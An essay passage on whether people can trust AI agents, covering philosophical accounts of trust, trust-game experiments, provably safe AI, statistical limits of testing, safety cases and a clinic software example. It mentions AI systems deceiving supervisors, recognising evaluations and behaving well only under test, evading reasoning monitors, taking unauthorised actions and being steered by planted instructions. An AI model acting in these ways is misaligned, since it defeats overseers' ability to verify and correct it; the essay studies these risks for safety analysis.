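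I am not sure this explanation is right. Your oldest friend's character may also determine that she will keep your secret, and we saw that this doesn't make her less free in the way that matters for trust. If you learned that her brain settled every decision in advance, you would probably still trust her. A better explanation might be that Johnny doesn't respond to Tavani's dependence on him. He would treat the red light the same way if they were going out for ice cream.

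Pettit (2004), in *Trust, Reliance and the Internet*, argues that relying on a person becomes trust when she knows that you are relying on her and you expect this to give her an additional reason to do what you are relying on her to do. On this account, Kant's neighbours were not trusting him when they set their clocks by his walk, because their reliance made no difference to him.

You can begin to apply Pettit's conditions to a language model. Suppose you write, "I'm counting on you to check the dates, because I can't miss my daughter's birthday", and the agent then checks them twice. The conditions might hold, or the words might have had this effect only because careful work tends to follow such sentences in the model's training text. You would have better evidence if the agent behaved differently when you really depended on it than when you used the same words to describe a film. Even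 then, Pettit explains people's responses by their loyalty, virtue or prudence, or their wish to be well thought of, and it is unclear whether a model has anything that plays these roles. I would say that some agents have a partial analogue of free hands, because they choose their own steps in light of what you want, but that nobody has shown they take your reliance as a reason.

People are granting this kind of discretion anyway, at least in programming. In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) describes giving an AI agent a template for recording decisions and explicit permission to pursue a software project's goal by any means the template allowed. In one afternoon the agent produced the code, a database design and six decision records, each with an open question for him. He answered the questions from his phone and never specified how to build anything.

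Lumbroso proposes that whenever an agent makes an important choice, it should say what would have made it choose otherwise. If two people have edited the same file and the agent keeps the newer version, it might say that it would have kept the older one if that version hadn't referred to something the project had removed. Someone else can then check whether the older version did refer to it. This matters because an explanation can persuade people without helping them judge whether the choice was right. He cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

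Lumbroso admits that his cases are illustrations without a comparison group, and that a skilled programmer might have got the same results by giving ordinary instructions. But they do show that a person can give an agent discretion and still know what it did. In another project, he had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language he couldn't read. He could test whether the app did what he wanted, but he would have needed someone else to verify the agents' reasons for writing it as they did. On those points he still depended on the agents, or on whoever had made them.

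### Is it really the makers we trust?

A natural compromise is that we rely on AI systems and trust the people behind them. Ryan holds that eBay's users rely on its algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraud. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design* suggests that when people call a technology trustworthy, they may be referring indirectly to the people who made and deployed it. Nickel, who didn't want to commit himself to the view that software can be trusted, sketched a version in which the developers exercise the discretion *through* the program.

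Courts and tribunals have sometimes taken the same view. In 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could travel first and claim a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. When he complained to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024. Moffatt had relied on the chatbot, but the airline owed him accurate information, and the tribunal ordered it to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

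Nguyen gives two reasons why trust in an object often can't be wholly trust in its makers. First, a climber wants to know whether her rope is still good after years of use, and she can't learn that from the manufacturer's intentions. Second, makers don't fully understand some of their systems, as when nobody can explain how a machine-learning program reaches its results. The second reason is also a problem for Nickel's sketch, because it is hard to see how developers could be exercising discretion over your flight when they don't know you exist and couldn't have predicted what their agent would do.

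Both points seem right about *confidence*. You can have great confidence in a program you have tested yourself, even if you despise the company that made it, and you can have very little confidence in an experimental program that your honest sister wrote. But neither point shows that anyone other than the makers could betray you. You trust a drug company to have tested a medicine properly and to have told you about the side effects, but not to make the medicine work in your case, because it can't promise that. If the medicine fails despite honest testing, nobody has let you down. Similarly, you might trust the makers of a booking agent to be truthful about how often it makes mistakes, but only rely on the agent not to make one tonight.

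Fei Song argues that we can and should trust whole networks of people and machines if the members capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some people unjustly even if everyone in it means well and every machine works. A hospital might have kind doctors and an accurate booking system but still give the worst appointments to patients who can't take time off work. This is a good objection to the claim that we *should* trust such networks. People might also have nobody to hold responsible, because each member can truthfully say that she did her part.

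So the compromise is largely right about who can owe you something, but trusting the makers still isn't easy, because you may not know who they are. One company may have trained the model behind your booking agent, another may have turned it into a travel service, and an airline may have supplied the wrong timetable.

### Trust games with machines

Economists have replaced one player in a trust game with a robot to test whether people treat machines differently. In *Trust in Humans and Robots* (2020), Eric Schniter, Timothy Shields and Daniel Sznycer compared three nearly identical games. The first was the usual game between two people. In the second, a robot decided how much to return, following what people had done in the same situation. In the third, the robot's decision also affected another person's earnings.

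People invested similar amounts in humans and robots. Their social emotions, which concern how people treat each other, differed between the human and robot games, but their other emotions did not. This fits the distinction between thin and thick trust quite well. The robots copied human behaviour, so the odds were about the same and people had little reason to invest less in them. But people's social emotions about the result depended on whether there was somebody to feel them towards.

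It is less clear how the result fits with betrayal aversion. If robots can't betray anyone, people should have been more willing to invest in them than in humans. Perhaps the effect was too small to detect in these games, or a dislike of robots cancelled it out.

Experiments with language models have given less consistent results. In *Adverse Reactions to the Use of Large Language Models in Social Interactions*, Fabian Dvorak and colleagues (2025) had 3,552 people play several two-player games. When ChatGPT took over the other player's decision, people became less trusting, fair, cooperative and trustworthy. This did not happen when they were unsure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding. If uncertainty about the partner made people cautious, we would expect the opposite. They seem to have reacted to knowing that a machine had replaced a person, though the experiment can't show whether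 they expected it to return less or resented dealing with it.

Experience can make people more willing to choose an AI partner. In *Humans Learn to Prefer Trustworthy AI over Human Partners* (2025), Yaomin Jiang and colleagues ran three experiments in which 975 participants chose between human partners and bots that ran on a language model. The bots behaved more generously than the humans. Participants didn't favour the bots when the experimenters hid which partners were bots, and they often credited humans with the bots' good behaviour. When the bots were labelled, participants avoided them at first but gradually came to choose them more often than they chose humans.

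The labels let people learn what each kind of partner was like, just as they might learn that one brand of kettle lasts longer than another. They might also have come to expect generosity *of* the bots, and to feel let down when one kept the money. Their choices would look the same either way, so to tell the difference the experimenters would have to ask, as Schniter and his colleagues did, how people felt when a partner they had chosen disappointed them.

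## How close to a guarantee can we get with an AI system?

If you could prove that an AI agent would never do any harm, you could rely on it without first deciding whether it is the kind of thing anyone can trust. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people should insist on such proofs before running any AI system powerful enough to be dangerous. A very capable system might bribe or deceive its supervisors, or fake the evidence that it is safe, but it can't prove something false, however intelligent it becomes.

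### Proof in place of trust

Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful computers to run only "proof-carrying code", which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets certain requirements. An AI system could write both the program and the proof. The computer would check the proof and run the program only if it found no mistake. People would still decide on the requirements, with help from AI, and would write the checker themselves. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking one is easy, and the checker can be a few hundred lines long. So you wouldn't have to understand the program or trust whatever wrote it.

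They expect these programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, because neural networks look too messy to prove much about. A network would first learn to do a job, and other software would then turn what it had learned into code.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of proposals, all of which have the same parts:

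- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates DNA sequences to diseases, and the specification forbids sequences that someone could use to make a dangerous virus. The verifier checks each order before the machine makes it. Nobody needs to understand the AI system that designs the sequences, since only its designs have to pass the check.

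Some specifications are easy to write, such as a rule that nobody can log in to a computer without a valid password. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. You could instead forbid something easier to measure, such as naming certain drugs, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a substitute can stop tracking harm once a capable system optimizes for it.

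Programmers can already prove things about real software. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the central part of an operating system). Tegmark and Omohundro say proving it correct took "gargantuan effort", but AI has since made such work easier. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues including Tegmark, tested whether language models could write programs together with proofs that the programs met a given specification. The models succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for this purpose, and 27% of the time in Lean, which mathematicians also use. The models did not have to write the specifications, and none of the programs had to predict how people would behave.

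There has been less progress on world models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several approaches to building them and says they "remain challenging to construct". No developer has published a guarantee of this kind for a general-purpose AI system.

### The assumptions behind a proof

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that nobody could ever guarantee a program's performance by proof. He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make physical machines do things. We learn how physical machines behave by observing them. For example, you can prove that a method of sorting names will put any list into alphabetical order, but not that your laptop will do it, because the memory might be faulty or someone might spill coffee on the keyboard.

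Many computer scientists were annoyed, and a group of them protested in a letter to the journal, headed *Editorial Process Verification*, that verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification lets us give up testing. According to a colleague he asked, the seL4 team has verified everything the kernel does but still tests the code that the proofs take for granted, how fast the kernel runs, and whether what they proved is what they intended. Paulson adds that people don't seem to find bugs in the verified code.

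Fetzer's argument shows that a proof about software is conditional, but such a proof can still be useful, just as an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is useful although it is conditional too. Tegmark and Omohundro claim more than the letter does. They say that the right hardware would make it "provably physically impossible" for a system to break its rules. Fetzer's objection applies to this claim, because a proof about a chip is really a proof about somebody's description of the chip. Tegmark and Omohundro partly recognise the problem, since they list errors in such descriptions among the things researchers still have to learn to measure and limit.

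They also argue that proof is the only way to be safe, based on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that anything true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a powerful AI system may well find it. But the theorem implies only that the property fails in some situation the axioms allow, which may not be possible in reality. If your description of a house leaves out the roof, you can't prove from it that the furniture will stay dry, even though the real house has a roof that keeps it dry.

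It is fairly easy to calculate what a conditional proof is worth. If the proof excludes harm whenever its assumptions hold, there can be harm only when they fail, so

P(harm) = P(assumptions fail) × P(harm, if they fail) ≤ P(assumptions fail).

If there is a 2% chance that the world model is wrong, no proof based on it can bring the bound on harm below 2%. The true chance of harm may be lower. For example, it is 1% if only half of the possible errors would lead to harm. But that is risky to assume about a system that might look for ways around its rules, because it would be looking for the errors that lead to harm.

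Other assumptions raise the bound. If there is also a 1% chance that the specification is wrong and a 0.1% chance that the hardware fails, the bound is 3.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports that Alan Turing distinguished machines that malfunction from machines that work perfectly and still don't do what people wanted. For example, a DNA machine whose specification forbids making any known virus could meet that specification and still make a new virus.

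A proof is also no help if the program that checks it has a mistake. This is a version of O'Neill's regress, but one of the easier ones to tolerate. Richard De Millo and colleagues objected in 1979 that proofs about programs are too long and tedious for anybody to follow. Tegmark and Omohundro can accept this because people only have to follow the checker, which is a few hundred lines long and can be read by several experts.

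Time is a bigger problem. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a system that acts over *n* steps, with a world model that has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong at each step. If the system provably meets its specification according to the model, it will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

When *ε* is 1 in 1,000, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They suggest running a system for a limited period and verifying it again before it continues. Dividing 1,000 steps into ten periods helps only if someone uses the breaks to find out where the world model has gone wrong, because otherwise ten periods at 90% each still come to about 37%. They also recommend checking the model while the system is running and having a backup ready, since you can't safely switch off the controller of a moving car.

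Critics doubt that an adequate world model is possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. They also admit that perfect physics wouldn't be enough, which is probably a more serious problem. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can work out from the laws of physics alone.

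Their main reply is that every way of making AI safe relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. This seems right. A company that relies on testing also assumes something about how people will use its product, and may never have written that assumption down. Writing it down lets other people challenge it, though it doesn't make it any more likely to be true.

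They also argue that if AI systems can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because doing harm may take much less knowledge than preventing it. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) says that in computer security the defender's uncertainty covers the whole system, while an attacker has to find only one way in.

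### A thousand clean runs

Without a proof, people must rely on testing. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that tests can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Tests can still put an upper limit on how often you should expect a program to fail.

Suppose an agent fails at a rate *p*, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is high, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any failure rate that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. To find the highest rate that remains, you solve

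(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05,

which gives a *p* of about 3/*n* when *n* is large. After 1,000 clean runs, this upper bound is about 0.3%, or 30 failures in 10,000 uses. The agent may be much better than that, but the tests haven't shown it.

A record without failures can easily make a system seem safer than the evidence shows. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a self-driving car travels a million miles without the test driver having to step in, its failure rate is "probably" less than one in a million miles. But a car that fails once every million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without failing. At 95% confidence, a million miles without a failure rules out only rates above about three per million miles.

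Testing becomes impractical when the disaster is rare. Americans have roughly one fatal accident for every 100 million miles they drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would need about twelve years. Engineers avoid this problem with bridges because they have a theory of why bridges stand up, but nobody has a comparable theory of language models. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while fewer than 0.4% now fail in a decade.

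The 3/*n* rule also depends on the runs being independent. Suppose the 1,000 runs were 20 tasks repeated 50 times each, and the agent always does the same thing when given the same task. The runs then count as only 20 tests, and the upper bound is about 14%.

Even independent tests tell you only about uses that resemble them. If one in ten real tasks is of a kind you never tested, then for all the tests show, the agent might fail at every one of those. The upper bound for all its uses becomes

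0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 100% ≈ 10.3%.

This is a very pessimistic figure, and you may have good reasons to think that the agent will cope with the new tasks. But the 1,000 clean runs are only a good reason if you can explain why the new tasks are similar to the old ones. Using a system can also change the conditions in which it works. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to the cars.

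More worryingly, the agent may be able to tell when it is being tested. Suppose it took 900 of the 1,000 runs for tests and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 100 show what it does when it thinks a task is real, so the bound for real tasks is about 3%. If it recognised every test, the runs give no bound for real tasks, just as sharing under a binding agreement doesn't show whether a partner would share without one.

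*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) showed that this is a practical problem. The researchers gave models records of tests and of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. The models dated from the first half of 2025, and more capable ones might well recognise more tests.

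### What developers could show in 2026

Reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts, is one way to find out whether it is behaving well only because it has noticed a test. This became harder in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored.

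OpenAI says in both its safety overview and its system card for Astra that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade them, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions.

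These are fair qualifications, but the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol also comes from testing. A model that breaks fewer rules in tests may have become safer, or it may have become better at recognising tests. Readable reasoning was one of the best ways to tell which. So OpenAI has better results for Astra than for the earlier model, but it is less able to tell what they mean.

Several outside experts were more worried about what other companies would do next. OpenAI had built Astra with looped Transformers, a design that lets the model do more of its work before it writes anything down. According to Fortune (2026), the experts feared that Astra would make the technique normal, and that other developers would take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, urged the company to lead efforts towards an industry standard.

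OpenAI had already acted as though its evidence was incomplete. During 2026, AI agents at more than one company took actions that nobody had authorised. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", and kept many other projects involving Astra paused until it could move them to more secure systems. These decisions were probably sensible, but OpenAI itself decided how much evidence was enough, and people outside the company had little way of judging whether it was right.

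*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Engineers have long written them in industries where accidents kill people. A safety case for an AI agent might combine a proof that the agent can't reach the internet, test results for its behaviour inside that limit, and an argument that the tests resemble real use. Critics can then challenge a particular step. But a safety case is meant only to show that a system is *acceptably* safe, so some risk remains, and someone has to decide how much is acceptable.

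Outsiders could also judge an AI system better if they could see the evidence for themselves. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could check claims that everyone else has to take from the companies' own documents. The pledges aren't yet evidence about any model, and how much the evaluators help will depend on what the companies let them see and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

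### Mending a clinic's reminders

You could make the loan to a colleague safe by removing your doubt, his discretion or your stake in what he did. Someone who delegates a job to an AI agent can try the same three approaches. Suppose a small clinic's program for texting patients about their appointments sometimes gives the wrong day, and the manager wants an agent to find and fix the fault.

To repair a clinic's program that texts appointment reminders, a programmer might write a specification requiring that every patient with an appointment get exactly one text, two days in advance, with the right date and time. For a program this small, an AI system could quite possibly produce a repair and a proof that it meets the specification. The proof wouldn't cover appointments that a receptionist had typed in wrongly. It also wouldn't protect a patient who had asked the clinic never to text her because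 her husband reads her messages, if nobody had included her request in the specification. Testing the program on last year's appointments might reveal that problem, but only if someone checked for texts it shouldn't have sent.

How much evidence the manager needs depends on whether a programmer will review the repair. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares a repair that a programmer reads before accepting with an identical one that the agent installs by itself. The programmer can catch the agent's mistakes, but without that review a subtle mistake may go unnoticed until the program fails. In the second case, the manager would need to know how much damage a mistake could do and whether the agent behaves consistently, since it will also make the next decision alone.

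She could therefore limit the agent's discretion by giving it a copy of the program with invented patients, no way to send texts and no access to the real system, and by paying a programmer to read the repair and install it. This works like the automatic debit, because nobody has to trust the agent not to text the patients if it can't. She would instead depend on whoever set up these limits, and agents have sometimes got past such limits. The agent would also still choose how to fix the program, and she couldn't take that choice away without doing the job herself.

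The programmer's review is also less safe than it sounds. Dykstra points out that agents can produce work faster than people can review it, and explain it in much the same fluent tone whether or not they have good grounds. A human colleague might say, "I'm not sure about this bit", which would tell the programmer where to look. Outsiders can also steer an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. If the agent approves a change, nobody is responsible for the approval unless the clinic has decided who is.

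Finally, she could reduce the stake. She could keep the old program, run it alongside the new one for a month and have a receptionist phone the patient whenever their results differ. She could also insure the clinic against claims. With the loan, only the lender stood to lose money, but here insurance could remove almost all of the clinic's stake without reducing the patients' stake. A patient who misses a scan because a text gave the wrong day may lose something that no insurer can pay back.

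With these precautions, the manager still depends on the programmer to read the repair carefully and on the agent's makers to have reported their tests honestly. She can trust these people in the ordinary sense. She also relies on the agent wherever the programmer's attention might slip.

Whether this is reasonable depends partly on the numbers. Suppose the agent saves the clinic £500 and has done 1,000 similar repairs in tests without a harmful mistake. If we take the upper bound of 0.3% as the chance of such a mistake, the odds of success are 997 to 3, or about 332 to 1. By the formula for a bet, delegating is worthwhile if a harmful mistake would cost less than about 332 × £500, or £166,000. But if one in ten repairs might be unlike anything in the tests, the bound rises to 10.3%, and that limit falls to about £4,400. The manager would probably still delegate, since she can have the receptionist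 phone people. But if checking the repair takes the programmer as long as writing one, the agent saves nothing and there is no reason to use it.

Refusing to use the agent can also put patients at risk, because human programmers make mistakes too, and few have a record of 1,000 clean repairs. If the clinic's programmer is more careless than the agent, the patients are safer with the agent. The clinic should compare the agent with whoever would otherwise do the job, not with a guarantee that nobody can give.

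Another of Dykstra's examples, an update to a system that delivers insulin automatically, is different. A wrong dose can kill someone before anyone restores the old version, and most patients couldn't tell that the update was faulty. If 100,000 people use the device, the same mistake could reach all of them in one night, so even 0.3% is far too high. The manufacturer could let an agent suggest changes but reasonably refuse to let it install them, even if the agent had never made a mistake.
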